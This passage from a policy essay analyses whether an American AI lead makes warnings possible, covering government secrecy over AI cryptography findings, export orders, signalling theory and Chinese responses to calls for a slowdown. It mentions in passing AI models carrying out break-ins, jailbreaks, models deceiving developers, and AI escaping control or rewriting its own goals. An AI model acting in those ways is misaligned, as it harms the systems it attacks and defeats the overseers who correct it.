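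Accounts of that report differ on whom OpenAI was racing. The Decoder and City AM name Google, Meta and xAI, all American companies. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) points to open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. All three retell the same report, so they aren't independent evidence of what OpenAI's executives were thinking.

The size of the margin is better evidence. Chinese models have lagged behind American ones by an average of about seven months on Epoch AI's index. If that was the gap in April 2025, OpenAI could have given testers several more weeks and still released o3 before any Chinese lab had an equally good model. It could not have counted on beating Google, which had released Gemini 2.5 Pro the month before. However, executives act on the gap they believe exists, and DeepSeek's success that January had convinced many people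 that China was closer. Amodei told ChinaTalk at the time that they were "way overreacting", although he also regarded DeepSeek as a serious new competitor.

Testing time seems to have stayed short. In July 2026 some testers told reporters they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, as American companies raced to release new ones (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026)). The article also mentions the rising cost of building good security tests, so competition may not be the only reason testers can't keep up.

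The late or missing safety reports from Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 are also consistent with domestic rivalry, since each company had closer American competitors than Chinese ones. But a company can publish late because it is disorganised or doesn't think the report matters, and nobody has shown that a particular rival caused any of these delays.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The employees who signed the July petition cited "intense competitive pressure", which could also include competition from China.

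Rivalry with China may affect lawmakers more than testing schedules. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that one law can bind every Western lab, so each would know that the others were taking the same precautions. Nothing comparable binds both American and Chinese labs. Opponents of such laws argue that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct". Fear of China could therefore block rules that would ease the domestic race.

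Analysts disagree about how much such rules would reduce the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. On that estimate, requiring developers to publish test results on time would hardly matter. A compulsory month of extra testing would matter more with a three-month lead, although it would reduce the lead by less if Chinese progress depends on copying American models.

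The events of late 2026 are some evidence against the claim that a close race makes labs secretive. The margin had probably shrunk, yet American companies disclosed a series of break-ins by their models between July and September, and Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek published more safety information in October and November. OpenAI also paused model training after the Hugging Face attack, Altman told reporters. A visible accident seems to have outweighed the pressure to hurry, at least for a while, perhaps because silence had become more embarrassing. Chinese companies may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers.

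A wider lead over China would do little to reduce the pressure American labs put on each other. Amodei now proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, without giving up the American lead. He acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

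## When governments want dangers kept secret

Labs that need the government's support to coordinate may have to give it something in return. Once officials treat the country's lead in AI as a national asset, they have a reason to control what lab employees say, because rivals can learn from a warning about a dangerous ability that the ability is within reach. America's lead could then deprive its lab employees of the freedom that premise 3 assumes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who favours a large American lead, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that within a few years the government would take charge of the main AI project and move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site.

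### How a lab's finding becomes a state secret

Under a 2009 executive order, American officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they can't simply classify a test result that belongs to OpenAI. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act makes data on their design secret from the start, even if a private company worked it out alone. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI.

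The government therefore gets control mostly by agreement. When a lab takes on classified work, its employees must pass a background check for a security clearance and sign a lifelong secrecy agreement before they can see classified information. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, to work on offensive hacking. Those engineers almost certainly hold clearances, so they couldn't tell the public what they saw a model do there.

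An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement can be fired and sued, but one who leaks classified information can go to prison. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years for giving a news site a single report on Russian election hacking. Courts have not let defendants in such cases argue that the public needed to know.

Employees with clearances have some protection if they take a concern to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but none if they go to the press. Most federal employees outside the intelligence agencies may give a newspaper evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which no American whistleblower law lets a lab employee do. But federal employees lose that right if officials have classified the information.

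A clearance doesn't give an employee access to every file either, because she also has to show that she needs to know. The state can therefore restrict a finding to far fewer people than a lab would. By the earlier arithmetic, that makes a warning far less likely, even before accounting for the threat of prison.

Export rules can restrict what people share even if they have no security clearance. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, unless the foreigner is a permanent resident or has similar status. Published information is usually exempt, so an employee is more likely to break these rules by explaining a result to a British colleague than by posting it publicly.

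Clearance and classification rules already apply to lab staff who do secret government work, but not to most of their colleagues. Export rules briefly applied to far more people in June 2026.

### The June order

On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had told it to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026). To ensure it complied, the company switched both models off for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Later that month the government let some approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)).

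The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly sent such notices to companies exporting chips to China. Using export law to control the mere use of a model was new, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

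The public first heard about the danger from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from it. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, which it considered minor and common to other models. If the government knew of something worse, it didn't tell anyone outside government. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of talks that followed as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Customers couldn't learn from that description what had been wrong.

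The order could also have prevented warnings, because foreign researchers can't notice faults in a model they can't access. As worded, it would also have shut out British government testers. Nobody has reported that a warning was lost in those 18 days. But Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply chain risk in February. After an episode like this, a lab has reason to fear consequences if it refuses the government's next request.

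### The pause on cryptography research

The next request had probably begun to take shape that summer. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to stop, partly because it feared China would steal the work.

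A *New York Times* report of 3 December made the NSA's request public. The agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further cryptography research to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal's summary (*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of them said Anthropic paused in October, and both said Google paused in November. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every lab had complied.

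In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement did not mention a pause.

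The government may go further. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and seeing any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

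The first look resembles what China requires under its rules on software flaws, and the first access that Anthropic, in its *2028* paper, feared the Communist Party would get. American companies can still complain publicly, but so far they mostly haven't. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

This episode counts against premise 3. For months, some employees at American labs knew of a danger to the encryption that most people rely on, but none of them warned the public. People with inside knowledge revealed the pause, starting with a report in The Information on 30 November, but not the weaknesses. The public learned of those from the NSA on 2 December and then from the companies.

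The delay also reduces the public's main benefit from a lead, which is an earlier warning. If an American lab finds a weakness in August and a Chinese lab would have found it in November, keeping it secret until December removes the whole advantage. But the Chinese lab might never have told the public, so the American lead could still have helped.

VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He relies on unnamed sources and doesn't identify the models. If he is right, the government has acted on dangers that users of similar models never heard about.

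### What secrecy protects

Some findings would help attackers more than anyone else. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described in detail how Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a new method for signing digital messages. Publishing those details was safe because no production system was affected. The later findings concern cryptography in use across the internet, which is slow to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, and they started with more warning than a hospital or a water company. A spy can also record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a method exists.

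Scientists have sometimes withheld results for good reasons. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would be useful in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, misled by a measurement of their own, relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

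The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts secrecy about methods but objects to halting the research. Writing the day after the *Times* report, she said that caution about disclosure is essential when systems in use are at risk, but that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in defence of testing their models. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, since "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

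In 1974, IBM researchers designing a standard cipher discovered a powerful general method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, which already knew of the technique, IBM kept it secret. The researchers strengthened their own cipher against it, but designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers vulnerable to it. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the technique around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the company had known of it for 20 years. The secrecy gave the United States an advantage and left other people's communications less secure than they believed.

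The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Other hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals. An agency that sees AI discoveries first would be tempted in the same way to keep the useful ones secret.

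### Warning people without helping attackers

In its advisory of 2 December, the NSA tried to warn people without revealing the dangerous details. It urged those responsible for national security systems to move immediately to quantum-resistant cryptography, but did not specify which systems were weak or what anyone had discovered (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The NSA and two other government offices added in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

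The first warning worked in part, as Google and Mozilla sped up their move to the newer methods. But bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who had to explain that there was no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. Three days later, the companies' statement was clearer about the source of the danger and the systems it didn't affect, without giving attackers a method, so the first warning could probably have been clearer too.

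Outsiders also need some way to check a warning that leaves out the evidence. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that this is easy for a complete attack like the one on HAWK, because the finder can share the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers keys from a weakened version. A lab that wanted to keep its code secret could instead break fresh keys generated by independent cryptographers, which would prove the ability without revealing the method. Checking is harder when a finding only speeds up an attack. The post notes that a computer-checked proof can help, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement. A zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s, could convince outsiders that a claim is true without showing why, but using one for a result this complicated could be slow and expensive.

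A lab could at least publish a digital fingerprint of its report on the day of the discovery, so that anyone could later confirm when it knew and how long the secret had lasted. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding this information.

The public can be warned about many AI dangers without being told how to carry out an attack. People can learn that a model helped testers plan a biological attack without seeing the instructions it gave. When a model deceives its developers, or a company leaves its monitoring off, a full account usually contains little that an attacker could use. The argument for secrecy is strongest for methods of attack and weak for failures of control, but a government worried about its lead may not distinguish between them. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. An employee who suspects they have done so can challenge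 the decision through official channels, but can't take the information to the public.

### Three nuclear cases

Nuclear history shows what can happen when a state controls most of the knowledge about a dangerous technology.

| Case | Who led | Who knew | Who kept silent | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report and Szilard petition, 1945 | The United States | Project scientists and officials; Soviet spies knew of the bomb | Officials; the scientists protested only in private | President Truman announced the bomb after Hiroshima; the report appeared, censored, in 1946 |
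| Kyshtym accident, 1957 | The United States, in nuclear weapons | Soviet officials and plant staff; the CIA within a few years | Both governments | An exiled scientist wrote about it in 1976; CIA files followed in 1977 |
| Chernobyl accident, 1986 | Neither side clearly | Designers knew of the flaw; Soviet leaders knew of the accident within hours | Soviet officials | A Swedish power station detected the fallout |

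In June 1945 a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, warned the US government that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to other countries first. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it. The Army refused to let Szilard publish it after the war.

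These scientists worked for the leading country, saw the danger first and were willing to object, as we would expect from premises 1 to 3. Their warnings still didn't reach the public in time. A public protest would have revealed the bomb to Japan in the middle of a war, so the government had some real reason for secrecy. But the Soviet Union still learned of the project from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, while most of Congress knew nothing about it.

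Kyshtym fits the argument for an American lead less well. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of nearby villages over the next two years and told the public nothing. The Soviet Union was rushing to catch up and its staff could not speak publicly, so the American lead produced no warning from inside the plant. The CIA found out about the accident but kept quiet. Critics of nuclear power later suggested that it wanted to protect America's young nuclear industry, though it may just have been protecting its sources.

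Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in Britain, mentioned the accident in *New Scientist* in 1976. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority called the story rubbish. The following year, a freedom of information request led to the release of CIA documents that supported Medvedev. Moscow didn't admit the accident until 1989, so American openness did help the public learn about it sooner, though still 20 years after it happened.

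The most useful warning about Chernobyl would have come before the accident. Tests at another Soviet plant in 1983 had shown that lowering the control rods, which should slow a reactor of Chernobyl's type, could briefly speed it up. The operators on duty in April 1986 apparently didn't know this. After the explosion, Soviet leaders said nothing publicly for almost three days. On 28 April, after alarms went off at Sweden's Forsmark power station, staff found radioactive dust on a worker's shoes, and Swedish officials traced it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

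### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Staff on the Manhattan Project, a wartime state program, could not resign and give interviews, but AI lab employees can. They work for several private companies that compete for customers, and the government can't classify their ordinary work without some form of control over it. Anthropic announced the June order the day it received it, which Groves would never have allowed his scientists to do. Outsiders can also buy access to most frontier models and test them, but they had no such access to the bomb.

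Other differences make secrecy easier to justify for AI. A country that stole an atomic bomb design in 1945 still needed uranium or plutonium and years of factory work, but someone who steals a method for breaking encryption may be able to use it the same week on rented computers.

Dangers in an unreleased AI model are also harder for outsiders to detect than nuclear fallout, which crosses borders whether or not anyone admits to it. When such a model fails a safety test, the failure leaves no trace outside the lab. In this respect it is more like the flaw in the Soviet reactors, which only insiders could have revealed before the Chernobyl accident.

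The comparison would be closer if Washington required clearances throughout the leading labs or put their most capable models into a government project. Employees would then face prison for revealing a test result, and a company might need permission to announce a danger. For now, the NSA's proposals concern cryptography, where the case for secrecy is unusually strong, and they don't cover most lab employees.

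## Whether warnings are believed across the rivalry

Even if a company's lawyers and a government's secrecy rules allow a warning to become public, people still have to believe it. Premise 5 of the argument for an American lead is that the public and governments act on the warnings they hear. But when companies and countries compete, listeners also ask what the speaker would gain if they acted on the warning.

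### What the speaker stands to gain

When a leader asks everyone to slow down, its rivals suspect a motive because a slowdown would preserve its lead. A follower would also benefit, since it would gain time to catch up. In 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A few months later he launched xAI to compete with OpenAI. He may have been sincere, but others couldn't tell that from his signature.

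Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages like this, which the sender loses nothing by sending. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the further the speaker's interests are from the listener's, the less the listener can learn from such a message.

Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 20% chance that an American lab is truly alarmed. An alarmed lab would call for a slowdown 80% of the time, but an unalarmed one would do so 60% of the time, because a slowdown would protect its position. The official should therefore raise the 20% only to 25% (0.16 ÷ 0.64) after hearing such a call. Now suppose the lab pauses its own training for a while. If an alarmed lab would do that 40% of the time and an unalarmed one only 4%, the official should raise the 20% to about 71%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the official's response should depend on how many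 times more likely an alarmed lab is to take the action than an unalarmed one.

The sacrifice also has to be large enough. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an action proves sincerity only if a pretender would lose more by taking it than they would gain from being believed. A lab wouldn't give up six weeks of lead to gain the equivalent of four, but giving up six weeks would be worthwhile if it expected new regulations to hold back its competitors for years.

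| Warning | Why a rival might dismiss it | What would make it harder to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| A leader asks everyone to slow down | The leader would keep its lead | The leader slows down first, alone |
| A follower asks everyone to slow down | The follower would gain time | The follower accepts limits that keep it behind |
| A lab announces that its model has a dangerous ability | The announcement advertises the model | Outsiders reproduce the result |
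| A lab admits its own mistake | It may be hiding a worse one | An outside evaluator confirms the account |
| A government warns about a rival country's models | It wants to discredit the rival | It publishes the same tests of its own country's models |

### What Amodei asked of China

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

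Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators and coordination among companies in democratic countries. In its third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones if they can verify compliance. Amodei promised that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, and he supported continued controls on chip exports and stronger measures against distillation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

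China would therefore have to limit its speed while the United States went on restricting its access to chips. How much China would lose depends on the kind of limit. Suppose Chinese labs are three months behind and both countries halve their speed. Chinese labs would then need six months to reach today's American level, doubling the American lead. Under a ceiling on capability, by contrast, American labs would stop at today's level until somebody could show that going further was safe, and Chinese labs would catch up in three months.

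Amodei mostly proposes limits on how fast AI advances. A Chinese official could believe everything he wrote about the danger and still see that his terms favour the United States. An American offer of a ceiling on AI capabilities would be more convincing, because the United States, as the leader, would be giving something up.

American readers had other reasons for doubt. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war, and noted that he had told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei contradicted himself in the essay by warning that powerful AI could escape human control while assuming that the first country to build it will control it.

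### How China answered

On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Many reports nevertheless treated his answer as a rejection of slowing down.

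Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, criticised Amodei's motives at length on 18 September and concluded that the American executives wanted to keep dominating the market. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners were trying to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers.

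The paper also compared Anthropic's statements with its actions. The essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. The company had signed computing deals worth well over $100 billion, and *The Wall Street Journal* had noted that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. OpenAI had endorsed the slowdown within days of releasing a new flagship model. These objections are reasonable, since by mid-September neither company had given up anything that outsiders could see.

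Researchers at Fudan University had made a similar argument in June, after Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share offering three days before the report and released two more powerful models five days after it. The researchers argue that figures such as the claim that Claude now wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic can both alarm governments and impress investors.

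The timing alone is weak evidence, because Anthropic writes about AI risk so often that almost any step towards a share offering would have fallen close to a warning. The report was also milder than the Fudan title suggests. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", and said that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint one.

The Fudan researchers also find it suspicious that Amodei didn't sign the 2023 letter and changed his mind only when his company was near the top. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, and the letter's proposed pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI while letting Anthropic catch up. If Amodei had cared only about commercial advantage, he would have had good reason to sign. His refusal fits his own explanation at least as well as theirs.

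Their objection about verification doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model inside an ordinary data centre while claiming to have slowed down. Anthropic acknowledged that an AI pause would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control. The Fudan researchers add that American labs increasingly work on classified military networks, where outsiders can see even less.

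Anthropic's critics have interests too. Global Times answers to the Chinese Communist Party, which wants China to catch up in AI. The newspaper also boasts that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, and strict rules on releasing model weights could threaten that success.

### The remedy and the diagnosis

The clearest Chinese rejection of a slowdown came at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Sam Altman each published an essay on pacing. The *South China Morning Post* reported the debate the next day. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

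Yet Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, so the two men may be worried about some of the same systems. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, reports that the panellists agreed AI was already helping to build its successors. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated, warned that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, but he also asked for mandatory incident reporting.

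Chinese readers may not have heard much of this. Xinhua's report on the forum quoted the hosts on Hong Kong's advantages as a place to discuss AI governance but didn't mention the argument over slowing down.

Beijing's AI safety framework made preventing a loss of control one of its principles in September 2025, a year before Amodei's essay. Chinese officials and state media have also believed American companies about particular models. The minister of state security treated Anthropic's Mythos as a real threat to China's infrastructure. The Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) recounts Anthropic's four break-ins and OpenAI's finding that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, without disputing either account.

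So the rival side believed the facts more readily than it accepted the request for a slowdown. This may be partly because a rival can use the facts. If an American model can break into Chinese power stations, Chinese officials need to know, whatever Anthropic hopes to gain by announcing it. They can believe the warning without giving up much, but if they accept a slowdown they could lose their chance to catch up. They may also use a frightening American model to argue for spending more on Chinese AI, in which case believing the warning could speed up the race.

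### China as a reply to safety concerns

The usual answer to Amodei in Washington was that America had to stay ahead. On 13 September President Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, but he also said he would put guardrails in place.

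Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less dismissive. He said that labs should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

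David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," he wrote. Zhang made nearly the same complaint in Global Times. Karpf, who wants the government to regulate AI companies, also objected to letting the company that was winning the race design the rules. Critics with otherwise very different views doubted Amodei for the same reason, so his message would probably have met suspicion even without the US–China rivalry.

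American companies had spent years teaching policymakers in Washington to give this answer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins the story in 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a vast project to build human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the US restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese companies.

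Opponents of safety rules later used the argument more directly. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His stated objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so the veto doesn't prove that the argument about China worked. In 2025 a group with funding from Meta ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge, and the group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

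Doug Kelly, the same group's chief executive, later went further, after Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Kelly said that lawmakers who call for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. On that view, an American's warning about AI helps China and can be dismissed without checking whether it is true.

Some people who warn about AI have also helped spread the argument that America must stay ahead. Transformer calls Amodei a key player in persuading Washington to restrict China's access to chips. Officials can accept his argument for staying ahead and ignore his point that a lead leaves time for caution.

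Transformer has a side in this debate as well. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on catastrophic risks from AI. But much of its evidence consists of public statements that anyone can look up.

A strict enough rule could end the United States' lead, so the argument about China is not always a pretext. But unless somebody estimates how long a rule would delay American development, the argument is equally persuasive against a one-day delay and a one-year delay. Astral Codex Ten expects current safety proposals to slow the United States very little. It notes that even Pause AI, which campaigns to stop frontier development, mainly wants an international treaty that China would have to sign.

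The essay *America First* argues instead that if only the United States can produce frontier models, it may be able to slow down alone, without waiting for a treaty. Slowing down alone would also be the most convincing signal an American government could send to Beijing, but it would be risky if Chinese labs turned out to be less dependent on American models than they seem.

Talk of a race also makes warnings harder to give in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

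### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay, which was a greater sacrifice than publishing an essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

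Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day margin that Raschka measured in early December. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety.

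The delay is a partial answer to Global Times' complaint that Anthropic had changed nothing. It came to light less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company was no longer trying to sell the offering. Its executives still have reason to care about the share price, but telling new shareholders that the next product will be late is unlikely to raise it.

A determined sceptic could reply that better security protects Anthropic's property as well as the public, and that outsiders can't see whether the next model would have been ready in November anyway. The sceptic could also argue that six weeks is a small sacrifice if Zhang is right that the prize is a set of rules that keeps competitors out for years. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the second point by confirming publicly when the company had planned to start. The third is harder to settle because it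 depends on what the eventual rules look like, but Amodei could weaken it by supporting rules that fall more heavily on Anthropic than on smaller companies.

Gao and Gong still rejected a slowdown two days later. The delay may have been too recent or too small to change their minds, or they may never have based their position on Anthropic's motives.

### What followed the warnings

Attention to AI risk rose sharply in September, but belief is harder to measure. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The warnings may not explain this result, because most Americans were already uneasy three years before Coxon resigned. In July 2023, 72% of American voters told YouGov that they wanted to slow AI development down and 8% that they wanted to speed it up. That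 survey asked a different question, and it was commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation.

Fear of extinction may have grown. In May 2023, 61% of respondents told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026). But the two results aren't directly comparable, because thinking a threat possible is different from being concerned about it. Only polls using the same question just before and just after Coxon's posts could show what the posts changed.

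In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China mostly reach richer, urban people, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. American warnings about AI therefore reach a Chinese public that seems to like the technology more than Americans do and has heard less from worried insiders.

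The companies made their commitments soon after the warnings, but the same events may have prompted both. Amodei says the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him to call for pacing. Both had also alarmed many employees. Anthropic might have delayed its training run even if Coxon had stayed. His resignation probably made it harder for executives to do nothing, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. There is better evidence for the attack's influence, because Amodei gave it as a reason.

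Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI before September, with Bessent in charge on the American side, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report from earlier in 2026 that Transformer cites. In late September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. It included a way to notify each other of AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November. The notification system looks like a response to events such as the Hugging Face attack, but the leaders were meeting anyway, and neither government has said that employees' warnings influenced it.

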